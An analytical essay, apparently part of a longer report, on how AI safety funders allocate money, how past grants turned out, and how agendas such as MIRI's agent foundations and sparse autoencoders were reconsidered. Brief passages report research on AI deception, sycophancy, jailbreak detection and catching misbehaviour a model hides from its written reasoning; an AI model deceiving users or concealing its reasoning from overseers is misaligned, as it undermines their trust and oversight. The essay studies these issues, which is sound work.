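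Parikh, who led the fund at the end, also disagreed with the common view that "evaluator hours" were the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He cared more about the field's ability to notice important, underrated considerations, and he doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop that ability.

### Is staff time the limit?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, instead describes itself as limited by staff time. In a May 2026 job advertisement, it warned that hiring one fewer person would leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. It told applicants that each of them would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It had often hired fewer people than planned, and it had closed one call for proposals because its staff couldn't run it and also create new organisations. In September it still named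 staff time as its main constraint.

In Open Philanthropy's annual reviews, Berger reported that its grantmaking on global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. On average, then, each person was handling at least 3.5 times as much money. He concluded that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly and missed opportunities as interest in AI grew.

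A year later, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had moved too slowly in 2024, when it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research. One reason was difficulty hiring senior people, including a failed external search for a programme leader. The other was disappointment with the results of past technical grants. It had been slow to recognise that more capable AI models were making safety experiments more useful.

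The second reason was Open Philanthropy's view of the research, not staff time. It had the money but spent less of it because it judged this whole type of research less promising than Berger later did. If Berger's later view is right, better judgement would have led to more spending, and the benefits of better judgement would be hard to separate from the benefits of more money.

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that its main donors were eager to give faster, so a lack of money was clearly not holding it back.

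### Five organisations that could use $10 million

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that so much money had to sit idle. In a comment on the advertisement, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study the behaviour of AI systems; MATS; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He pointed out that the Fund's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of investigation. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the Fund should stop if it doesn't.

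Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money.

- **It wants other donors.** An organisation may not want to depend on Coefficient, and money from elsewhere is scarcer. Hiring more people at Coefficient wouldn't solve this directly.
- **The extra work falls below the bar.** More staff wouldn't change that either, unless they discovered that Coefficient had underestimated the work.
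- **It has only recently become able to spend more.** Coefficient can't recheck every grantee's needs every few months. This is a shortage of staff time.
- **It is waiting for a decision.** A renewal or expansion may be in the queue with nobody free to investigate it, which is also a shortage of staff time.

He added that Alexander's information might be out of date. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the last year. That doesn't show whether the five could use $10 million more.

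Muehlhauser replied that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees already received money from Coefficient. He had specific information that made him doubt some of the others, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choice. His main point was that the two funders do different work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, while most of the new staff time on his team would go into working out what was missing, designing an organisation to provide it and finding a founder.

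The two positions are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 million would do 8 units of good if given to an existing organisation now, but 12 if Coefficient kept it until next year. The same amount would do 20 units if given to a new organisation, but setting one up requires a grantmaker Coefficient doesn't have. Coefficient should then turn down the existing organisation, despite having money to spare, and still be desperate to hire grantmakers.

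By the same numbers, the loss from a missing grantmaker is smaller than the advertisement implies, because the delayed money can still be spent next year. Coefficient loses the difference between 20 and 12, or 8 units per $1 million, rather than the whole 20. The loss would be larger if very powerful AI arrived so soon that next year's money could achieve much less. If money kept until next year were worth only 5 units, Coefficient should give it to the existing organisation now, as Alexander suggested.

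Hiring criteria also affect the shortage. Alexander had heard from another Coefficient grantmaker that applicants needed about six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, naming four colleagues who had joined during or soon after their studies and had directed large sums in grants within 18 months. A commenter replied that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient can also take on only as many beginners as its experienced staff can manage. Even so, a funder that values each hire at tens of millions of dollars in faster grants has a strong reason to try people from less familiar backgrounds.

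Coefficient's growth later in 2026 suggests that the limit was flexible. Its shorter investigations and larger grants need less staff time per dollar. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams, so $1 billion a year is about $23 million per person. On 15 October, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles, though it still accepted expressions of interest and Coefficient may have just finished a hiring round.

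### The first $100,000 and the last

Another response to a shortage of grantmakers is to have more people make grants part-time. Manifund (2026) argues that the first $100,000 many people grant will do more good than the last $100,000 a professional grants. A professional can know only so many people and topics. Someone outside the large funders may know two or three excellent projects that no professional has heard of, and can fund those before running out of good ideas.

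Manifund's claim is plausible because it compares one person's best grants with another's worst. A regrantor could be a worse judge than the professional on average and still make better use of a small budget. Suppose the regrantor's first, second and third $100,000 would do 9, 5 and 2 units of good, and the professional's last $100,000 would do 6. The regrantor's first $100,000 does more good than the professional's last, but the second and third do less. The claim is therefore a reason to give small budgets to many people, but not to keep increasing each budget. Manifund plans to increase the budgets of people who make good grants, but it will have to identify those people first.

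In a post asking for donations, Manifund supports its claim with successful grants it picked in hindsight. It doesn't compare them with a professional grantmaker's marginal grants from the same year. Regranting is also hard to scale. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and giving away $1 billion would take 10,000 regrantors at $100,000 each.

EA Funds argues that the field has too few organisations, rather than too few people to evaluate them. It is raising money for the new Transformative AI Fund because it expects far more philanthropic money to arrive soon. It thinks the number of founders depends partly on money, because someone with a safe job is more likely to start something if a first grant of $25,000 is easy to get. It also prefers open applications to searching for founders, because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have thought to request.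 If it is right, Coefficient could hire many more people to plan new organisations and still miss some of the best ones.

### Too many changes at once

None of these episodes isolates the effect of money, because the research, the applicants and the funders changed at the same time. When the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money in 2023, ChatGPT had just brought public attention to AI, and MATS was producing more researchers who needed support. Applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, though some of those applicants might have gone to the Future Fund, a major funder, if it had survived.

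The same problem affects the recent growth. Since 2024 Coefficient has changed its leaders, approval process and grant sizes, and AI models have made new kinds of experiment possible. If the research it funded in 2026 turns out better than what it funded in 2023, the larger budget will be only one possible explanation. Most of the available numbers also measure grants rather than research results.

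Changes in the Long-Term Future Fund's bar could allow a better test. A project that scored 2.7 would have failed in August 2023, when the bar was 2.9, but passed by spring 2024, when the bar was back to about 2.5. Researchers could estimate what the extra money bought by comparing what became of funded and unfunded projects in this range, although the managers may have scored differently as the bar moved. The fund hasn't published the individual scores this would require.

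### When research gets cheap

Past budgets are also a weaker guide to the future because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do some safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable failures in small open models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

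A funder can use AI agents to do research without first finding and training people. It buys computing power instead, which is much faster than hiring staff for a new organisation. For this kind of work, doubling the budget could quickly double the number of experiments.

Somebody still has to choose the questions and check the answers. Suppose a project costs $100,000 with human researchers, and a senior researcher needs two weeks to choose its question and check the result. A budget of $1 million pays for ten projects and takes 20 weeks of their time. If agents cut the cost to $5,000 per project, the same budget would pay for 200 projects, which would need 400 weeks. A senior researcher who works 50 weeks a year could handle only 25 of them in that year, at a cost of $125,000, leaving $875,000 unspent.

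The problem largely disappears if a computer can check the results, because the funder can then try all 200 ideas and keep whatever works. It gains little from predicting the winners. Similarly, in the model of picking projects from a pile, better selection was worth less to a funder that could afford a large share of the pile. Cheap research therefore makes choosing less important where there is a reliable test, as there was for the ten failures, and more important where there isn't one.

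Even with automatic checks, somebody has to decide which failures to test for. Agents could make a model score much better on sycophancy while nobody works on a more dangerous failure that has no test yet. Parikh's doubts about "evaluator hours" apply here too, because spending more hours comparing the agents' proposals won't help if every proposal addresses the wrong problem.

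## How past grants turned out

A funder could choose better if it knew which of its earlier grants had worked. In AI safety, detailed public reviews cover two small funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. The reviewers used very different definitions of success, and most said little about whether the research made AI safer.

### Searching for what grantees produced

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked back at 28 grants that the fund had made in November 2018 and April 2019. He did not judge five of them, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. For the other 23, he asked whether each grantee had achieved the grant's stated purpose or something similarly valuable. He wanted 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time, so he ran short searches on Google and two online forums, mostly without contacting anyone.

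| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, perhaps because he counted the five unjudged grants as non-successes, which gives a rate of 39% by number of grants and 33% by money. If those five and the six grants he found very little information about all succeeded, the rate would be 79% by number. Those six were also larger on average, at $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the other 17 of the 23.

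When Sempere searched for a grantee's work and found nothing, he at first took that as a sign that the grant had failed. He changed his mind after following up on some of the grants and learning that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published two of his grant assessments as examples. One covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor, which he thought mattered most. The other assessment covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, when it became financially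 independent. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, largely on the organiser's word.

These ratings compare each project with what people had hoped for it, so they don't show how much good the grants did in total. One of the six grants in the top group might have been worth more than the other 22 grants combined, or all six might have been modest projects that went smoothly. Sempere thought the success rate might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk, but one reader wondered whether a fund looking for rare hits should have failed more often.

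Grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. This is the most useful finding for research choice because, if it is right, the fund could have partly predicted a project's success when it made its decision. Sempere also thought researchers with vaguer plans had done worse, but admitted he might be calling their plans vague because the projects had failed. A reviewer could avoid this problem by rating the plans before looking up the results.

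Sempere kept the grant-by-grant version private and shared it with some of the fund's managers. He worried that public criticism would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and that a mistaken rating would be especially unfair. These are good reasons for discretion, but without the details other funders can't check his ratings or learn from the three clear failures.

### The missing video game

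In 2024 another outsider looked through the fund's grants and wrote the forum post *Review of Past Grants*. The post singled out $100,000 the fund approved in July 2022 for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of designing an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the author could find no trace of the game.

The manager who evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect. The fund made it when money was unusually plentiful, and the manager probably wouldn't approve it again. But $100,000 would pay a competent software engineer's market salary for only two to five months, and most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing.

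A commenter pointed out that the grant could have failed in two ways: the paid developer might not produce a game, or the game might not change anyone's mind. The second is hard to predict, but the first should be much easier, so a fund with many grantees who deliver nothing may have a problem vetting applicants.

The value of even a finished game can be hard to judge. One of the fund's managers mentioned a game about an AI that makes paperclips, which attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. The manager didn't know of anyone who had gone into technical safety research because of it, but someone else in the discussion knew several people who had learned safety ideas from it and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000.

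The fund's grantees had to submit progress reports every six months, so its managers knew more about results than outsiders did. In the discussion of *Review of Past Grants*, one manager agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations. The fund had already commissioned some but was "unhappy with the results". The manager didn't explain why, so it is unclear whether the evaluators did a poor job or the task was too hard. The manager wanted to find a better approach and listed seven areas worth reviewing, from technical safety to public communication. Each would need its own measure of success, which may be part of the difficulty.

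An outside evaluation, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), looked mainly at how the fund worked. It recommended the fund to donors because the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. Giving What We Can spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning. It also told the fund to record its reasons for grants more fully. Without those reasons, a later reviewer can't tell whether a project succeeded for the reason the fund expected.

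Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* notes that the fund's successor has a different team, so even a complete record of the fund's results would be a weak guide to the successor's judgement.

### Good and poor fits at Manifund

Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion, has published doubts about some of its grants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) discussed three favourite grants and three that seemed less suitable. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and described these opinions as low-confidence.

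| Recipient | Amount | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a new research group | $143,200 | First money for a new agenda |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology | $37,000 | Other donors avoided the subject |
| A 2024 survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | Quick, and drew in other donors |
| Epoch AI, for a new benchmark | $200,000 | Confidential, and might do harm |
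| AI Frontiers, a publication | $250,000 | The regrantor was funding his own organisation |
| SaferAI, a policy research group | $100,000 | Possibly growing too fast |

Richardson mostly asked whether a grant suited the regranting programme. A grant was a good fit if it reached a new project early, filled a gap that larger funders had left, or drew on a regrantor's private knowledge. A poor fit could still pay for excellent work. The three poor fits totalled $550,000, nearly three times as much as the three favourites.

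The grant to Epoch AI for a new benchmark is harder to judge. Companies now train models by rewarding correct answers, so a benchmark of difficult questions with reliable answers could help them build stronger models. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had exclusive access to most of it. Richardson worried that the new benchmark might also speed up AI capabilities and so raise the risk of a catastrophe. If so, a better benchmark would do more harm, and a reviewer who only checked whether Epoch had delivered it would still call the grant a success. Richardson acknowledged that people disagree about whether faster progress is harmful. Because the proposal was confidential, outsiders couldn't assess the risk for themselves.

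The evidence of success was mixed for the favourites. ChinaTalk's audience had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. The research survey got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's edition, and its author didn't produce the optional formal report for policymakers that he had proposed. Richardson would still have supported the survey, but one of the two regrantors who had funded it was less enthusiastic.

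Dan Hendrycks, the regrantor for the AI Frontiers grant, objected to its inclusion because the publication was only a couple of weeks old. He suggested that Manifund look instead at his earlier $190,000 grant for WMDP, a test of whether models have knowledge useful for making weapons of mass destruction. Manifund later listed WMDP among its successes.

### Seven successes out of 201 projects

Manifund published that list in 2026 while raising money for another year of regranting. It covers seven projects that had received about $740,000 in total. According to Manifund's public database, they account for about a seventh of all the money regranted and 3% of the 201 projects. Manifund had asked the AI model Claude to rank its past grants, and included most of Claude's top picks in the list.

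Manifund argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". This could be true if a few projects are worth far more than the rest and none of the other grants did serious harm. But someone has to show that the successful grants were worth more than the whole programme cost.

For some projects on the list, Manifund could point to researchers using the work. DeepMind and Anthropic use interpretability tools from Neuronpedia, whose first funding was $2,500. WMDP became the standard test for researchers trying to remove hazardous knowledge from models. This kind of use is better evidence of safer AI than the amount of money a project raised, though it doesn't prove that AI became safer.

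Other entries relied more on fundraising. Manifund estimated a tenfold return on its $335,000 for Apollo Research because it believed Apollo had raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. Investors may be paying for expected profits as well as safety benefits, so the figure is weak evidence of what Apollo's research had achieved.

### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's most ambitious claim was about Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models as they train. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, about $143,000, in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn. In 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

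Manifund (2026) asked what the early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and compared that with the $599,700 that Timaeus had raised in 2023:

return = (20% × $160 million) ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53.

A 53-fold return would turn the regrantors' $143,000 into $7.6 million. Manifund had regranted $5.2 million in total, so it concluded that this grant alone would more than pay for the whole programme.

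The result depends heavily on the 20% share. Manifund thought that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but chose a lower share because Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute, might deserve much of the credit. Four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus, so counting each founder equally would give a share of 57%. The grant's size is also uncertain, since only the $108 million base is guaranteed.

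| Credit given to Timaeus | Return on $160M | Value of Manifund's stake | Return on $108M | Value of Manifund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | $1.9M | 9 | $1.3M |
| 10% | 27 | $3.8M | 18 | $2.6M |
| 20% | 53 | $7.6M | 36 | $5.2M |
| 50% | 133 | $19.1M | 90 | $12.9M |

With the full grant, Timaeus needs about 14% of the credit for the stake to match all of Manifund's regranting. With only the guaranteed money, it needs slightly more than 20%, which is just above the share Manifund itself assumes.

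The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution. Whenever a startup sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself each year, so its valuation rises in proportion to the money it raises, which gives the 53-fold increase. If Timaeus had sold 20% each year, the first investors would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original fraction after the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their return would be 27-fold, and Manifund's stake would be worth $3.9 million. If Timaeus had sold 10% each year, the stake would be worth $5.6 million.

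These corrections change the size of the return, but the measure itself is circular. The $32 million credited to Timaeus is money that a later funder decided to spend, so the measure counts a cost as a benefit. If Coefficient had given Resolution $16 million instead of $160 million, the 2023 grant would look a tenth as good, even though Timaeus's research would be the same. If Coefficient overpaid, its mistake would make Manifund's choice look better.

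Startup valuations can be wrong in the same way, but investors lose money if the company never finds customers. Resolution has no customers to correct such a mistake. Its founders describe their research plans as bets that could all fail.

Coefficient's opinion is still some evidence, because it had given Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025 and could see its work before making the larger grant. But Resolution says the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant, and much of the decision must have been based on Irving and on plans for new research. Jesse Hoogland, who led Timaeus, also believed that Manifund's public support had helped Timaeus win later grants, so those grants are weaker evidence that Manifund chose well.

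Richardson's earlier review is a better way to judge the 2023 grant. In it, Richardson reported that Timaeus had published many papers and confirmed a central idea of its agenda, that models go through distinct phases as they train. But Richardson also admitted to having only a shallow understanding of the research.

### Being early and being right

Manifund concluded that "donation timing can matter a lot more than the donation target". Its example was MATS, the research training programme, where it said that in hindsight the first donation was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation today. That may well be true, since the first donation could decide whether the programme existed, while an extra one now pays for a small expansion.

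In the example, the money goes to an organisation that is now known to have succeeded. A donor in 2023 had to choose among many new projects without knowing which would become the next MATS, so the fair comparison is with the average early grant, including those that failed.

Manifund's own numbers allow a rough version of this comparison. By its method, Timaeus was worth $7.6 million and Apollo about $3.4 million. If every other grant was worth nothing, the regranting programme returned $11 million on $5.2 million, or about $2 per dollar, compared with $53 per dollar for Timaeus. Many of these grants were made early, so most of that difference came from which project was funded. The true average could be much higher, because Manifund hasn't valued most of the other projects and many of them are recent. Finding out would require a review of all 201 projects.

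The regrantors' behavior at the time is better evidence for Manifund's view. Austin Chen of Manifund recalled that everyone thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, but each regrantor waited for another to fund them. If so, choosing the groups was easy, and acting quickly made the difference. But Chen recalled this after both groups had done well, and other groups that seemed obviously good may have disappointed. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor for Timaeus, had also mentored Hoogland, so he had unusually good information about the group.

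It is also unclear how much the early money changed. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found other funding anyway and that Manifund helped it start several months sooner. If Timaeus would certainly have found the money three months later, the grant bought three of the about 34 months of work done by the time of the merger, or 9%. Even if one accepts the $32 million, that share is worth $2.8 million, which is 20 times what the regrantors paid but much less than Manifund's $7.6 million.

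Manifund argues that a few months can be extremely valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it automates its own research. But a head start in 2023 doesn't necessarily last until then. Resolution says it launched in 2026 because AI systems had only recently become good enough to help with theoretical research. If that determined the launch date, starting Timaeus three months earlier may not have made Resolution launch any sooner.

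### Why these reviews favour successes

A funder that makes enough grants can publish an impressive list of successes without any skill at choosing projects. Suppose a funder picked 201 projects by lottery and their values followed the lognormal distribution from the earlier model. Its best project would typically be worth about 15 times the median if s = 1, and more than 200 times if s = 2.

Funders also have reasons to judge their own grants favorably. Manifund wrote its 2026 list to attract donors, and its reviewers know many of the regrantors and grantees personally. Richardson's criticism shows that staff can be frank, but a colleague added notes to the same review saying that the three poor fits weren't necessarily bad grants. Outsiders have biases too. *Review of Past Grants* singles out a failure, and one commenter asked for a fair sample instead of cases picked to show success or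 failure.

Failures are harder to find than successes because successful grantees publish, raise money and announce their work. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund once expected to check results mainly when grantees applied for more money. People whose projects failed are probably less likely to apply again, so this method would miss many of them. Some grants never appear in public reports. Bergal and colleagues reported that 52 recipients, who got $1.41 million of the $12.16 million paid between January 2022 and April 2023, had asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. They may have wanted privacy for reasons unrelated to their results, but outside reviewers still can't include them.

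None of these reviewers followed the applicants whom the funders rejected, so they couldn't tell whether the funders chose better than a lottery would have. Suppose half of a fund's grantees succeed. The fund is choosing well if only a tenth of the rejected projects would have succeeded with the same money, but no better than a lottery if half would have. Researchers in other fields have followed rejected applicants to make this kind of comparison.

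A fairer review would start with a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, and use reviewers who don't work for the funder. One commenter on *Review of Past Grants* guessed that a fund should spend 2 to 8% of its budget on evaluation. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 250 grants totaling $10 million in 2022, according to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023). For a fund of that size, evaluation would cost $200,000 to $800,000 a year, or $800 to $3,200 per grant.

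Reviewing past grants could pay for itself with a small improvement in judgement. In the model of picking from a pile of projects, with s = 1 and one application in ten funded, a fund that spends 5% of its budget on reviews breaks even if they raise its selection accuracy from 0.30 to 0.33. But the reviews can only improve later grants, and a fund may lose much of what its managers learned if it replaces them or closes.

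## Research agendas that were later reconsidered

A research agenda can use funding and occupy researchers for a decade, even though individual grants usually end after a year or two. Three well-documented cases of agendas being reconsidered since 2016 involve a theoretical research institute, a popular method for interpreting neural networks, and an AI company.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

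The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and was among the first organisations to work on AI risk. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy approved four grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totalling $14.6 million.

MIRI argued that developers who lack a precise theory of how an AI system should reason will make small early mistakes that could make a powerful system extremely hard to align. In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined five recent results that MIRI considered its best. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics for reviews, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would reduce risk.

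Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the five results combined to what a bright graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. They also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because so few people were qualified to judge the work. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also hoped that MIRI would bring more researchers and more varied ideas into the field.

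MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence of how much progress it had made.

Open Philanthropy changed its mind a year later, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction and praised it. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical. The head of its technical safety work put the chance that this kind of theory would significantly help to build safe AI at about 10%, even if researchers developed it fully, but still wanted to fund some of it because few others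 would.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years. It saw the pros and cons much as before and let a committee set the amount. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant it had received, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. Together with earlier funding, this brought Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget and almost nine times what it had given in 2016.

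Eight months later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that its main research project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in the project to keep focusing on it. He couldn't tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI also skipped its winter fundraiser because it already had strong support and didn't yet have a new plan to show donors. It lacked a promising research idea, and a larger budget would have done little to change that.

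The project that failed was a mostly secret effort, begun in 2017, to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to align than current machine learning. The 2016 reviewers had not assessed that project, so its failure does not show that they were right. MIRI continued some of its agent foundations research. The advisers' point about deep learning has stronger support, since deep learning did produce today's most capable systems. By 2023 MIRI's leaders had themselves lost hope that technical research would be fast enough, and MIRI's 2024 strategy update ranked it below policy and communications. One researcher, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

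A funder that gives an idea a 10% chance of success should expect it to fail, so the failure doesn't make the early grants a mistake. The later increases are harder to defend, because the published case had barely changed since 2017. The money did have benefits beyond the failed project. Evan Hubinger was doing research at MIRI and mentoring two newcomers in 2020, and he later became the main regrantor for Timaeus. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of benefit in 2016.

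### Sparse autoencoders

A neural network computes with layers of simple units called neurons. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of understanding a network by working out what each neuron does. One famous neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron.

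A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to unpack them. It takes the activity x of one layer and approximates it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activity and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. There are usually many more patterns than neurons, but the training discourages using many at once, so for any piece of text most of the f values are zero. The hope is that each pattern will correspond to one idea that a person can recognise.

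Nobody has published what research on sparse autoencoders cost. Much of it happened inside AI companies, which supplied the staff time and computing power. The enthusiasm for it is easier to document. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding and offered sparse autoencoders as a way to find better ones. In *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Scott Alexander wrote that the company claimed to have "gazed inside an AI and seen its soul". He explained that the work appealed to safety researchers because it might let people tell whether a model was doing its task or only pretending to. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling the method to larger models one of its two main goals.

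In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, published a test of whether the method was useful in practice. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples to identify harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

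The team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each part of the layer's activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used only one of the autoencoder's patterns couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also gave a linear probe the autoencoder's approximation of the activity instead of the original. That probe did worse too, so the autoencoder had probably lost some of the relevant information.

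The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets. A detector could therefore have relied on formatting rather than harmfulness. The team fixed this for every method, so the linear probe benefited too.

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They said their own experiment would not have been enough to make them change course, but other groups had reported similar disappointments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, researchers on that project said they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished once they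 found a strong method to compare against. Smith's and Kantamneni's teams were not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both papers.

These experiments tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful. In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, questioned whether anyone had needed the autoencoders at all. Cammarata concluded that the neuron for cats and cars detected a V shape shared by both. He blamed most of the confusion on Inception v1's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in improved designs of the same size trained on the same data.

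The response to the essay was mixed. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in parts of a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. That was a single model, so in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times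 as many neurons. A person trying to follow a large model's reasoning would therefore have far more neurons to examine.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, found more support for Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also performed better in DeepMind's similar task.

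Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at breaking whole networks down into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. One reason was that models had become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and another was that the company had real incidents to investigate. An agenda can lose priority because other work has become more necessary, even if nobody has shown that the agenda failed.

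Researchers could probably have foreseen the disappointing results of DeepMind's tests. Linear probes were well known in 2023 and took little compute, so researchers could have compared sparse autoencoders with them before investing so heavily, and a funder could have made that comparison a condition of further support. The problem with the evidence for superposition was much harder to spot, and that evidence had also convinced Cammarata, who had spent years studying neurons. Trying sparse autoencoders was a reasonable bet, but scaling them up before comparing them with simple alternatives was an avoidable mistake. Extra money at that stage would probably have paid for larger autoencoders.

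### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was about twice the total of its four grants to MIRI. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from that partnership. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work.

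The funder argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that close involvement would let it respond to unpredictable events, and that this was more valuable than backing any particular line of research.

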